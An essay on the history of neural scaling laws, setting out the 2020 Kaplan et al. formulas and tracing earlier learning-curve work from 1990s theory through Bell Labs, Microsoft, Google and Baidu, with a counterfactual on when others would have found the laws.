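# Scaling research before 2020, and how soon the scaling laws would have been found without OpenAI's paper

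## What the 2020 paper found, and what finding it earlier would mean

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known set of these formulas comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), published on 23 January 2020 by ten researchers at the AI company OpenAI. The paper showed that a language model's error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as all three quantities grow. Four months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), cites the scaling study as the reason for training such large models on comparatively little text.

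Some of this was already public. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published power laws for several kinds of network in 2017, and Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had published a formula joining model size and data size in September 2019. If OpenAI had kept its results to itself, how much later everyone else would have had them depends a good deal on which results are meant.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

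A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the text that Kaplan and colleagues used averaged 1.4 tokens per word. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues studied the Transformer, a network design from 2017.

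Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and its unit is the nat. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in twenty, and a loss of 2.3 nats to about one in ten. Researchers measure the loss on text that the model did not train on, because a network can memorise its training text and still predict new text poorly (overfitting). Error on unseen data is called generalization error, and a plot of it against the amount of training data is a learning curve. Some error, called the irreducible error, remains however large the model and the dataset become, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue.

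Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. For a Transformer a simple estimate works well: six operations per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and working out the corrections takes about twice as many again. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so GPT-3 took about 3,650 of them. (The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gives 3,640 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long 2020 commentary on GPT-3.)

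A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, it is a straight line with slope b. For loss against model size, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076, which they write as a positive number because they put model size in the denominator. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%. Going from one million parameters to two million cuts the loss by the same percentage as going from one billion to two billion. For data the exponent is 0.095, so training on ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 10^−0.095, or about 0.80, a cut of about a fifth.

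These returns are small, since halving the loss through model size alone would take roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. But they are regular, so someone can train a set of cheap small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate how well an expensive model will perform before paying to train it.

### The experiments and the formulas

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages, or about 23 billion tokens, that Reddit users had linked to and others had rated well. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. The parameter counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. When the embeddings were included, models of different depths appeared to follow different trends, but nearly all fell on one line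 once the embeddings were left out. The team also varied the number of layers, their width, the length of text a model sees at once, and the batch size (the number of tokens the model processes between parameter updates).

To isolate model size, they trained models of many sizes almost to the point where further training stopped helping, on the whole dataset. For data, they took a single 36-layer model, trained it on subsets of different sizes, and stopped each run when the loss on test text no longer fell. For compute, they looked up the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of spending, then adjusted the result for the fact that most runs had used the same batch size. Out of this came three laws, with N for parameters, D for tokens and C for compute in petaflop/s-days:

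- L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, when only model size limits performance
- L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095, when only data does
- L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, when only compute does and the experimenter splits it in the best way

The exponents matter most because they describe how fast loss falls with scale. The large constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. According to the paper, the compute law holds over eight orders of magnitude, the model-size law over six, and the data law over more than two, so the data law was tested over the narrowest range. The joint formula also fit the smallest data subset, about 20 million tokens, poorly.

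The paper also found that the shape of a Transformer hardly affects its loss when the number of parameters is fixed. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network with GPT-2's proportions. The type of network did matter, since older recurrent networks (LSTMs) did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

The single-variable laws describe what happens when one thing is scarce and everything else is plentiful. In practice a laboratory runs short of several things together, and for model size and data Kaplan and colleagues proposed a joint formula:

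L(N, D) = [ (Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D ]^αD

Here αN and αD are the exponents for model size and data, and Nc and Dc are constants. The second term vanishes as the data grows without limit, which leaves the law for model size, and the first vanishes as the model grows without limit, which leaves the law for data. In between, the larger term dominates, so enlarging a model on a fixed dataset soon stops helping much. The fit implies that an eightfold larger model needs only about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. The authors chose the form partly on principle (it has to reduce to the two simpler laws and still work when text is split into tokens differently) and partly on an argument about behaviour at very large D, which they call speculative. Researchers still have not settled its exact shape. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared the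 2020 form with the simpler sum of separate terms that became standard after 2022, and found that restoring an interaction between size and data cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

The paper's last result is how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. The team fitted another formula, for loss as a function of model size and the number of training steps, and looked for the model size that minimised loss at each budget. The best size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget. By this rule, ten times the compute should go into a model about five times larger, trained on about twice as much text, and training should stop while the loss is still some 10% above where it would settle. Common practice was to train smaller models for longer, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their method would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. DeepMind's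 Chinchilla study corrected the exponent to about 0.50 in 2022, according to the survey of exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" noted that its own laws contradict each other at large enough scale. If data grows as slowly as the paper's allocation rule recommends, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law permits. The paper estimated that this happens at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must fail at that point or sooner. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute. The paper also acknowledged that it had no solid theory of why any of the laws held.

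### Findings that need separate dates

"The scaling laws" is therefore a name for a bundle, and different people could have found different pieces of it in different years.

| Part | The 2020 version | What would count as finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in data | Exponent 0.095 | A straight log-log line for error on unseen data against the amount of training data |
| Power law in model size | Exponent 0.076 | The same against the number of parameters, with data plentiful |
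| Joint formula | L(N, D) | One equation that predicts error when size and data vary together |
| Law in compute | Exponent 0.050 | Lowest achievable loss as a function of total training operations |
| Allocation rule | Model size grows as C^0.73 | A quantitative rule for dividing a budget between size and data |
| Scope | Transformer language models, up to eight orders of magnitude | The relations above for this kind of model, over a range wide enough to trust |

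A good part of what makes the paper convincing is its scope, the range of scales over which its trends held. Many curves look straight over a short range. A power law that fits over a factor of thirty could be the middle of a bend, and nobody would bet millions of dollars on extending it. A range of six or eight orders of magnitude reduces that risk without removing it, and it also let Kaplan and colleagues show that a power law fitted their model-size data better than a logarithm did.

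A rival group could have found the law in model size without arriving at 0.076, because exponents shift with the dataset, the form of the equation and the counting method. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that, for loss against compute, Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted exponent was 0.057 and the Chinchilla study's was 0.155 to 0.178, and that which equation fits better depends on whether the count includes embeddings. If a finding had to be correct to count, OpenAI's own 2020 allocation rule would not count, so it seems fairer to ask when somebody else would have published a rule of that kind, whatever its exponent.

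### Measured, published, noticed, acted upon

Historians of science have long found it hard to date discoveries. Thomas Kuhn, whose account Schindler defends in *Scientific Discovery*, held that a discovery requires both observing that something exists and understanding what it is, and that these can come years apart and from different people. Schindler's example is the striped magnetic pattern on the ocean floor, which Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff mapped in the late 1950s without understanding it. The explanation came in 1963. Kuhn and Schindler had natural kinds such as oxygen in mind, so their account needs some adapting to apply to fitted curves. For the scaling laws, it is enough to separate four steps: someone measures the regularity, someone publishes it, other researchers notice it, and someone spends money or changes plans because of it.

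According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, OpenAI had completed the work before Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper appeared in September 2019. If that is accurate (there is only OpenAI's word for it), OpenAI had its measurements at least four months before it published them, and two groups found the joint formula independently at about the same time, a case of multiple discovery. OpenAI probably also acted on the results before publishing them, since the GPT-3 paper came out four months later, which is a short time to plan, train and write up the model.

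In December 2021, DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* referred to a power law "as discovered by Kaplan et al." Yet Kaplan and colleagues cite power laws in dataset size from as early as 2001, and describe the Baidu group's work as perhaps the closest to their own. DeepMind's phrase is good evidence that people had read the Kaplan paper, but very weak evidence that it was the first to measure a power law.

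The molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed in 1972 that a published finding can go unnoticed because it is premature, meaning that no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge. *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery* recounts that he also thought scientists were right to ignore such claims. The standard example is Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which was neglected for thirty-five years after 1865. A curve that fits well but that no theory explains could be premature in this sense.

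A finding can also arrive later than it could have. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, call a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods then available, would have understood it, and could have appreciated its implications. Their own example is sexual recombination in bacteria, which Lederberg and Edward Tatum observed in 1946 but which could technically have been observed by 1908. Bacteriologists had taken it for granted that bacteria only divide. For the scaling laws, technical feasibility is perhaps the easiest condition to meet. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced several essential results for language with Transformers of only two layers, reading 100 tokens at a time. But they knew what they were looking for, and Zuckerman and Lederberg concede that any verdict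 of lateness is "retrospective conjecture". Any estimate of how long a finding would have taken without the people who made it is also conjecture.

A laboratory that built large models before 2020 may have been acting on the scaling hypothesis, a belief that often accompanies the scaling laws, without knowing the laws themselves. In the strong form that *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks will bring out ever more sophisticated behaviour. Someone can believe this without having fitted a curve, or doubt it while accepting every curve in the 2020 paper, because the curves concern loss, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on tasks that people care about.

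### Three histories without the paper

"Without OpenAI's paper" can describe at least three different pasts, and they probably differ by years.

In the case of the withheld paper, OpenAI runs the study and uses the results but keeps them private, and GPT-3 still appears in May 2020. This is a real test only if the secrecy also covers the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, partly to test the predicted power law, and they printed a graph of loss against compute that extends the trend by two further orders of magnitude. If that graph stays in, the compute law becomes public only four months later than it did, even with the original study withheld. The case also requires that nobody talks. That is a generous assumption, because one of the study's two lead authors also held a post at Johns Hopkins University, and its acknowledgements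 list eleven people for discussions and comments on drafts.

If OpenAI had instead built GPT-3 out of conviction, without running the study, the world would still have seen that a very large model works. The model would have been somewhat different, because the decision to train so many parameters on so few tokens came from the study, and there might not have been a neat series of smaller models to plot. Gwern's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said of the atomic bomb that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Competitors would have learned from GPT-3 that scale is valuable in general, but they would not have learned any exponent. They would have had the same hint if OpenAI had run the study, built GPT-3 and kept the study secret.

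If OpenAI had had no scaling programme at all, there would have been no GPT-2, no GPT-3 and none of the 2018 work on batch sizes that the scaling study relied on. In that case, whether other laboratories believed in scaling would matter more than whether they had measured it. Gwern argued in 2020 that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people for a model like GPT-3 and lacked only the belief that it would work. He pointed out that by late October, five months after GPT-3 was announced, nobody had released a model even a tenth as large. If he was right, removing OpenAI's whole programme would delay far more than the discovery of the scaling laws. But he was an outsider inferring other laboratories' intentions from what they had published, and five months is not long to wait for a project of that size.

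The main question is what would have happened if OpenAI had withheld the paper. This scenario changes one decision, which OpenAI could easily have made the other way, and keeps the rest of the field's history as close as possible to what happened. The aim is to estimate the counterfactual delay, which is the time between January 2020 and the date when another source would have made the same finding public. Each part of the finding has its own delay, which is zero if that part was already in print by January 2020, however few people had read it.

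## Learning curves in theory and in early measurements, 1992 to 2017

The power law in data has by far the longest history of the six parts of the 2020 finding. Physicists and mathematicians derived such laws for idealised learning machines in the early 1990s, and by 1993 engineers at Bell Labs were using one to decide whether a network was worth training for three weeks. Over the next quarter century, other groups measured how error changed with the amount of data for text, speech and images. They did not always describe the relationship as a power law, and they rarely varied anything except the data.

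### The statistical mechanics of learning

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that calculates the average behaviour of many particles without tracking each one. Around 1990 several groups applied its methods to neural networks, treating a network's weights (its parameters) like the particles and its error on the training examples like their energy. In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) assumed that training is a noisy process that ends in a randomly chosen network, with low-error networks more probable than high-error ones. A number called the temperature sets how strongly low error is favoured. A fixed rule, usually called the teacher, supplies the right answers, and they aimed to calculate how often the trained network would be wrong about a new example.

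The hard part is averaging over all the training sets that chance might have produced. An exact treatment exists (the replica method), but it is laborious, and theorists often used a shortcut called the annealed approximation, which averages over training sets at an earlier and easier stage of the calculation. With this shortcut, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, sorted the possible curves into four kinds. For a machine that has seen t examples, the error falls in proportion to:

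- t^−1, if the teacher makes no mistakes and only one setting of the machine's parameters is right
- t^−2, if the teacher makes no mistakes and a whole range of settings is right
- t^−1/2, if the teacher's answers are noisy and the machine always gives the same answer to the same input
- t^−1 again, but down to a floor above zero, if the answers are noisy and the machine itself answers at random, with probabilities it has learned

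A simple example shows where the exponents −1 and −2 come from. Suppose a machine has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 from random numbers labelled "below" or "above". After t examples, the gap between the highest "below" and the lowest "above" is of the order of 1/t. The machine puts its cut-off somewhere in that gap, so it misjudges a share of new numbers proportional to 1/t. Now suppose that no number ever falls between 0.4 and 0.6, so every cut-off in that range is equally right. If the machine picks at random among the cut-offs that fit its examples, it misses that range with a probability of the order of 1/t, and when it misses, its error is also of the order of 1/t. Its expected error is the product of the two, which is of the order of 1/t².

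### The biased coin

Noise slows learning because the learner has to average it out. In the simplest case, a learner estimates the probability p that a coin lands heads as the share of heads in n flips.

Let p be 0.7, and score each flip 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The variance of one flip is p(1 − p), or 0.21. The flips are independent, so their variances add up, and the number of heads in n flips has a variance of 0.21n. Turning that number into a share means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves 0.21/n. The typical error of the estimate is the square root of this:

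√(p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 0.46/√n

After n flips the estimate is typically off by 0.46/√n, which is 0.046 after 100 flips and 0.0046 after 10,000. A hundred times as much data makes the error ten times smaller, so the exponent is −1/2. The coin's bias changes the 0.46 but not the exponent. In the Baidu study, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues get the same exponent for a fair coin by counting every possible sequence of flips. The average absolute error they calculate is about 1/√(2πn), or 0.04 after 100 flips.

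The exponent also depends on how one measures error. Cross-entropy loss is flat around its minimum, so a slightly wrong estimate adds very little loss. For the coin, the extra loss is about the squared error divided by 2p(1 − p). The average squared error is p(1 − p)/n, so p cancels and the extra loss is about 1/(2n), with an exponent of −1. In 1993 Amari and Murata, in *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, proved a general version of this for models with m adjustable parameters (the coin has one). If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true rule, the loss on new examples approaches H0 + m/(2t), where H0 is the irreducible error and t is the number of training examples.

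So classical theory predicts an exponent of −1 for the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured, which makes the gap between theory and measurement wider than it would be with the familiar −1/2. Halving the reducible part of the loss takes twice the data if the exponent is −1 and four times the data if it is −1/2. With the 2020 exponent for data, 0.095 (Kaplan and colleagues leave off the minus sign), halving the loss takes about 1,500 times the data. The comparison is rough because their formula subtracts no irreducible error. Subtracting one would make the slope steeper, but the correction would have to be implausibly large to raise the exponent from 0.095 to 1.

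### Why the theory missed the small exponents

Hestness and colleagues found exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 on real tasks, and knew of no earlier theory that explained them. Earlier theories didn't explain them because they assumed that the machine has a fixed number of parameters, that the examples far outnumber the parameters, and (in the simplest versions) that some setting of the parameters gets everything right. Learning then means estimating a fixed list of unknown numbers, and each further example makes the machine's existing estimates more precise.

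In *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), Amari proved that for noiseless yes-or-no problems, the error, measured as an entropy, falls as d/t whatever the machine's architecture, where d is the number of parameters and t is the number of training examples. The number of parameters sets the height of the curve, but under these assumptions a better design cannot change the exponent of −1.

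Language keeps presenting a learner with new things to learn. A toy model can represent these as an endless list of separate facts, where the k-th most common fact appears with a probability proportional to k^−1.1. After n examples, a learner has probably met the facts whose probability is above about 1/n, or roughly the first n^(1/1.1) on the list. It still gets the others wrong, and their combined probability shrinks only as n^−0.09. A value other than 1.1 would give a different result, but the model shows how a small exponent can come from the data, through the rate at which facts become rarer down the list. A theory with a fixed number of parameters and unlimited examples cannot capture this effect.

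Seung and colleagues found that the annealed approximation generally gives the wrong shape for the learning curve when no setting of the network can reproduce the rule exactly. This is the case in almost any practical task.

More recent theory tries to explain the exponent by properties of the data. Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, derive it from how quickly the variation in the data falls off from the most important directions to the least, and from how smooth the function is that the network has to learn. Their basic proof concerns kernel regression, a simpler method than a neural network, and extends to Transformers only with extra assumptions, so it is probably best to treat their account as one candidate explanation.

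### Bell Labs, 1993

At AT&T Bell Laboratories, training a single network on the full database of handwritten digits could take weeks, so the engineers could not try every design they thought of. Comparing the candidates on a small sample is faster but can pick the wrong one, because learning curves can cross. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues illustrate this with three classifiers, where the best one at 10,000 examples is no longer the best above 15,000.

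They proposed to extrapolate each candidate's curve instead. With l for the number of training examples, their model is:

- error on test examples = a + b/l^α
- error on training examples = a − b/l^α

The training error approaches the floor, a, from below and the test error from above, because a network trained on few examples fits their quirks and so does better on them than on new ones. An unknown floor makes a power law harder to fit, since the curve is not straight on a log-log plot and a wrong guess about the floor gives a wrong exponent. The Bell Labs team avoided this problem by subtracting the training error from the test error. The floor cancels, leaving 2b/l^α, which is a straight line on a log-log plot with slope −α. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and therefore the floor.

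They first tried the method on a simple linear classifier with 256 inputs, which had to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. From errors at training sizes up to 2,560, they made an excellent prediction of the curve out to about 15,000. A small network with one hidden layer and about 1,100 weights also gave straight lines. The main test compared LeNet, a network for reading digits, with a modified version that had additional feature maps (the parts that detect patterns in an image). After training on 12,000 digits, it was clear that the modified version would do better, but the team wanted to know by how much before committing three weeks to a full run. They fitted the curve to three points and extrapolated it to 60,000 digits, where it predicted that the modified version would have less than half of LeNet's error. The result of the full run agreed well with the prediction.

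Their exponents fell between 1/2 and 1, as the theory of the time required. But they also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which the theory did not account for. They suspected that the limited number of inputs was responsible. In hindsight, the pattern looks like an early sign that the exponent depends on the task.

People who rediscover this paper today sometimes present it as the discovery of the scaling laws, 27 years early. Set against the six parts of the 2020 finding, it contains the following:

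| Part | In the 1993 paper |
|---|---|
| Power law in data | Yes: a power law with a floor, for classification error, over one to two orders of magnitude |
| Power law in model size | No: LeNet and one enlarged version, with no series of sizes |
| Joint formula | No: each network has its own a, b and α |
| Law in compute | No: training time is only a cost to avoid |
| Allocation rule | No: a method for choosing which network deserves a full run, but not for splitting a budget between size and data |
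| Scope | Handwritten digits, at most 60,000 of them |

The claim holds for the power law in data, which would have been found no later without OpenAI's paper, at least in this general form. Bell Labs also had the idea that made the 2020 paper useful to OpenAI, predicting the result of a large training run from small ones, but it did not have the other five parts.

The exponents in the 1993 paper also favored a different strategy, looking for an architecture with a lower error floor. If α is 1, ten times as much data removes 90% of the error above the floor, so a network soon gets about as good as it will ever be. Cortes and colleagues therefore used their curves to look for architectures with lower floors. With an exponent near 0.1, ten times the data removes only a fifth of the error above the floor, so more data still helps after many tenfold increases. Readers of the 1993 paper had little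 reason to expect gains to continue for that long.

### A billion words at Microsoft, 2001

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) came out of an effort to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. Rather than start with better algorithms or features, Banko and Brill tested what would happen if they gave an existing method far more data. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", or "principle" and "principal". Any well-edited text could serve as training data without manual labeling, because it already contains the right answers.

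Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used to train a program to choose between commonly confused words. They trained four kinds of learner on this text: Winnow and the perceptron, which adjust weights on features of the surrounding text, a naive Bayes classifier, and a simple memory-based learner that used only the word before and the word after. They tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that were not in the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. Banko and Brill called the curves "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in data added about the same number of percentage points.

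That describes a logarithm, and the paper didn't fit a power law. But Hestness and colleagues later thought the error in the same results seemed to follow one. The printed accuracies for two sets of words allow a rough check. Between one million and one billion words, accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.24% to 98.78%, and on "among" and "between" from 81.83% to 90.21%. If the error followed a power law between those points, the exponents would be about −0.16 and −0.09. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, but they do show that results published in 2001 already had error falling far more slowly than the classical theory predicted.

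Banko and Brill also graphed model size, which grew with the training text. They treated this growth as a storage problem. Hestness and colleagues estimate that for Winnow and the memory-based learner, model size grew roughly as the 0.72 power of the data. The learners grew automatically as they met new words and contexts, and Banko and Brill never varied model size while holding the data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of model size on error from the effect of data.

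They did suggest that the field should put more effort into enlarging its training collections and less into comparing methods on small ones, which sounds rather like later arguments for scale. One of their experiments supports this. Combining several classifiers by a vote helped when the training text was very small, did little beyond a million words, and reduced accuracy on the largest training sets.

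### Bigger n-gram models, 2001 to 2008

Goodman (2001), another Microsoft researcher, measured actual language models in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*. These were n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of what followed the preceding few words in the training text. A trigram model uses the two preceding words and a 5-gram model uses four. Goodman trained on 100,000, one million, ten million and about 284 million words of business news, and measured cross-entropy in bits per word, the same kind of loss that OpenAI would later use.

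One of his experiments varied both the amount of data and the n-gram order, which ranged from 1 to 10, plus 20. The order is a crude measure of model size, because a longer context means more distinct sequences to store. With 100,000 words of training text, going beyond trigrams helped little. With the full text, going from 4-grams to 5-grams lowered the loss by 0.06 bits, 6-grams by another 0.02 and 7-grams by another 0.01. So the best model size increased with the amount of data, which qualitatively matches the joint formula of 2020.

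But the gains from size ran out quickly, because n-gram models rely on tables of word sequences. A particular sequence of seven words hardly ever occurs twice, so a table of sequences that long seldom helps with new text. Anyone who took n-grams as a guide to language models in general would have concluded that increasing size soon stops helping.

Goodman used different amounts of data to see which techniques kept helping as data grew, and many did not. His best combination of techniques beat a standard trigram model by a full bit per word on the smallest training set and by about three quarters of a bit on the largest. He also came close to asking the allocation question. He set aside the trade-off between memory and performance and left finding the best system at a given memory size mostly to future research, though he called that the more practical and more interesting problem.

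Google trained much larger models. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens, about seven times as many as were used to train GPT-3 thirteen years later. The largest model held 300 billion n-grams. GPT-3 has fewer parameters, at 175 billion, but the two numbers are hardly comparable because each n-gram records one particular sequence of words and is useful only when that sequence recurs. The work was largely engineering, including a system that spread training over many machines and a method that needed less computation to handle sequences absent from the training data.

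Schwenk (2008) wrote that Google's entries in the evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST had "powerfully demonstrated" the effect of doubling a language model's size, and that training on billions of words had become standard in large translation systems. So by 2008 one part of the field, machine translation, took it for granted that bigger language models were better and built accordingly. This belief was closer to the scaling hypothesis than to a scaling law, but narrower than either, because the aim was better translation and nobody expected general ability from models built from word counts.

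### Speech and images, 2015 to 2017

By the mid-2010s, neural networks had become the dominant method in speech and vision, and both fields had large labelled datasets. Baidu described Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, in a 2015 paper whose first-named author, Dario Amodei, later co-wrote OpenAI's scaling study. According to Hestness and colleagues, the Deep Speech 2 team kept the network at 68 million parameters, trained it on different amounts of speech, and found that the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the system gets wrong) fell as a power law with more training data. The labelled dataset contained 11,940 hours of speech in about eight million utterances.

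This is a clean measurement of the power law in data for a large neural network, made more than four years before OpenAI's paper. But the team used only one size of network, with 68 million parameters, and a network of that size must stop improving at some point. If the curve starts to flatten, results from a single size can't show whether the network has reached its capacity or there is nothing more to learn from the task.

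In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google did a similar study for images, with a dataset of 300 million pictures. They concluded that accuracy "increases logarithmically based on volume of training data size". Hestness and colleagues quote this conclusion with some puzzlement, because their own image classifiers followed a power law.

A power law and a logarithmic curve are easy to confuse. If a classifier's error follows a power law with an exponent of −0.1 and is 40% after training on 10 million images, it will be 28.5% at 300 million. A logarithmic curve through the same two points differs from the power law by at most about half a percentage point between them, which is easy to miss in a handful of training runs. At about 130,000 times the original data, the power law still gives an error of about 12%, while the logarithmic curve reaches zero and then goes negative.

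Sun and colleagues, like Banko and Brill, could therefore have been looking at a power law and reasonably called it a logarithm. The choice of formula hardly matters for deciding whether to collect twice as many images, but it does matter for predicting the performance of a model a thousand times larger than any that exists. Such a prediction requires measurements over a much wider range.

### Why the data varied and the model size did not

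Researchers before 2017 had good reasons to plot error against data. Data was expensive to label and slow to train on, so it was worth knowing how much the error would fall with more of it. They had much less reason to plot error against model size, partly because the available theory predicted that adding parameters without adding data would increase the error. If the error is d/t, for d parameters and t examples, doubling the parameters doubles the error. Seung and colleagues concluded that the number of examples should generally grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a network eight times larger needs eight times the data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that such a network needs about five times the data to avoid an overfitting penalty.

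A larger network can still be better if the smaller one is unable to express the rule, because its floor will be lower. Putting the two effects together gives something like

loss = floor(N) + N/(2t)

for a network with N parameters and t examples. This already has the outline of a joint formula. The theory supplied the second term but gave no general account of how the floor falls as N grows. Finding that out would have meant training a long series of networks of different sizes with plenty of data for each, as Kaplan and colleagues did for their model-size law.

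None of the earlier text and digit experiments was designed to measure how error changes with model size. Bell Labs compared only two versions of one network, and the learners at Microsoft grew automatically with the data. Goodman varied the order of his n-gram models, but models of that kind could make little use of the extra size. Computing time may explain part of the omission, since a single full run at Bell Labs took three weeks. But the team there also trained its 1,100-weight network on twenty different samples of data at each training size, and could presumably have used some of that effort to try twenty different widths instead. The results might not have followed a tidy power law, because error on digit recognition gets close to its floor quite soon.

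Compute was missing for a related reason. Training an n-gram model is mostly counting, and the amount of text determines how much counting there is, so researchers don't have to choose between a larger model with less training and a smaller model with more. Neural networks introduce that choice because the same number of operations can go into more parameters or more tokens. A law in compute or an allocation rule only becomes useful once researchers have to make that choice.

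## Baidu's 2017 experiments

On 1 December 2017, Joel Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu Research published a study of learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Earlier groups had mostly trained a model of fixed design on increasing amounts of data. The Baidu team searched for the best network at each amount of data, and recorded both its size and its performance. As far as they knew, nobody had done this across such a broad range of tasks. According to the *Scaling laws literature review* by the research group Epoch AI, the modern study of scaling laws arguably began with this paper.

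Baidu had a practical motive for the experiments. In an announcement that the investment site ETF Trends republished, Baidu Research wrote that the search for better architectures "often depends on epiphany", and that a more reliable way to improve accuracy would be welcome. A company can plan to collect more data and buy more computers, but it needs to know how much they will improve accuracy.

### How the team measured a curve

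For each task, the team followed roughly the same procedure:

1. They took a network that recent papers had shown to be among the best, reproduced its published result, and removed most of its regularization (devices that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters).
2. They shuffled the training set and cut it into shards, each about twice as large as the one before, over a range of two to three orders of magnitude. A typical series began with 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%. A separate validation set, which overlapped with none of the shards, served to score every network.
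3. On the smallest shard, they trained many versions of the network with different numbers of layers and units, and kept the version with the lowest validation error.
4. For each larger shard, they estimated how much larger the best network would be, trained a range of candidates, and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters.
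5. They plotted the lowest error on each shard against the size of the shard, with both axes logarithmic. A second graph showed the size of the winning network.

Regularization can make a large network behave like a smaller one, so a regularized network's parameter count is a poor guide to how much capacity a task needs. The team kept some regularization in their translation models, randomly switching off 20% of the units during training (dropout), but got similar exponents without it.

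Each point on these graphs is the best result from a search, so the study took about 50 years of GPU time. The longest runs lasted six weeks, and the largest networks often ran out of memory on the largest shards.

In its translation experiments, the team first trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on shards of a German–English dataset with about 130 million tokens in each language. Each network's error followed a power law down to a floor, the form that Bell Labs had used in 1993, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300. When the team instead searched for the best network for each shard, the exponent was only about −0.128.

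As a network of fixed size gets more data, its error falls fairly fast toward a minimum and then levels off. The steep exponent describes the part of the error above that minimum. Larger networks have lower minimums, so the shallower exponent describes the best error that a network of any size reaches with a given amount of data. This curve follows the lower edge of the individual networks' curves, moving to a larger network as each one runs out of capacity. It falls more slowly but for longer, and it is the relevant curve for anyone who can train a larger network whenever they have more data.

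### The exponents

All the language and speech networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sequence one step at a time. They included LSTMs and the recurrent highway network, which does several layers of processing at each step. The image classifiers were ResNets, deep networks with connections that let information skip layers.

| Task | Networks | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data |
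|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, errors per token | LSTM | −0.128 | 74% |
| Word language models, cross-entropy loss | LSTM, recurrent highway network | about −0.066 | 86% |
| Character language models, cross-entropy loss | Recurrent highway network | about −0.094 | 81% |
| Image classification, top-1 error | ResNet | −0.309 | 49% |
| Speech recognition, errors per character | Deep Speech 2, attention model | about −0.299 | 50% |

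Top-1 error counts a picture as wrong unless the network's first guess is right. For the same ResNets, the exponent is −0.488 for top-5 error, which accepts a right answer among the first five guesses, and −0.350 for cross-entropy loss. The exponents in the table therefore depend on both the task and the error measure, and they aren't enough on their own to show that images are almost five times "easier to scale" than words.

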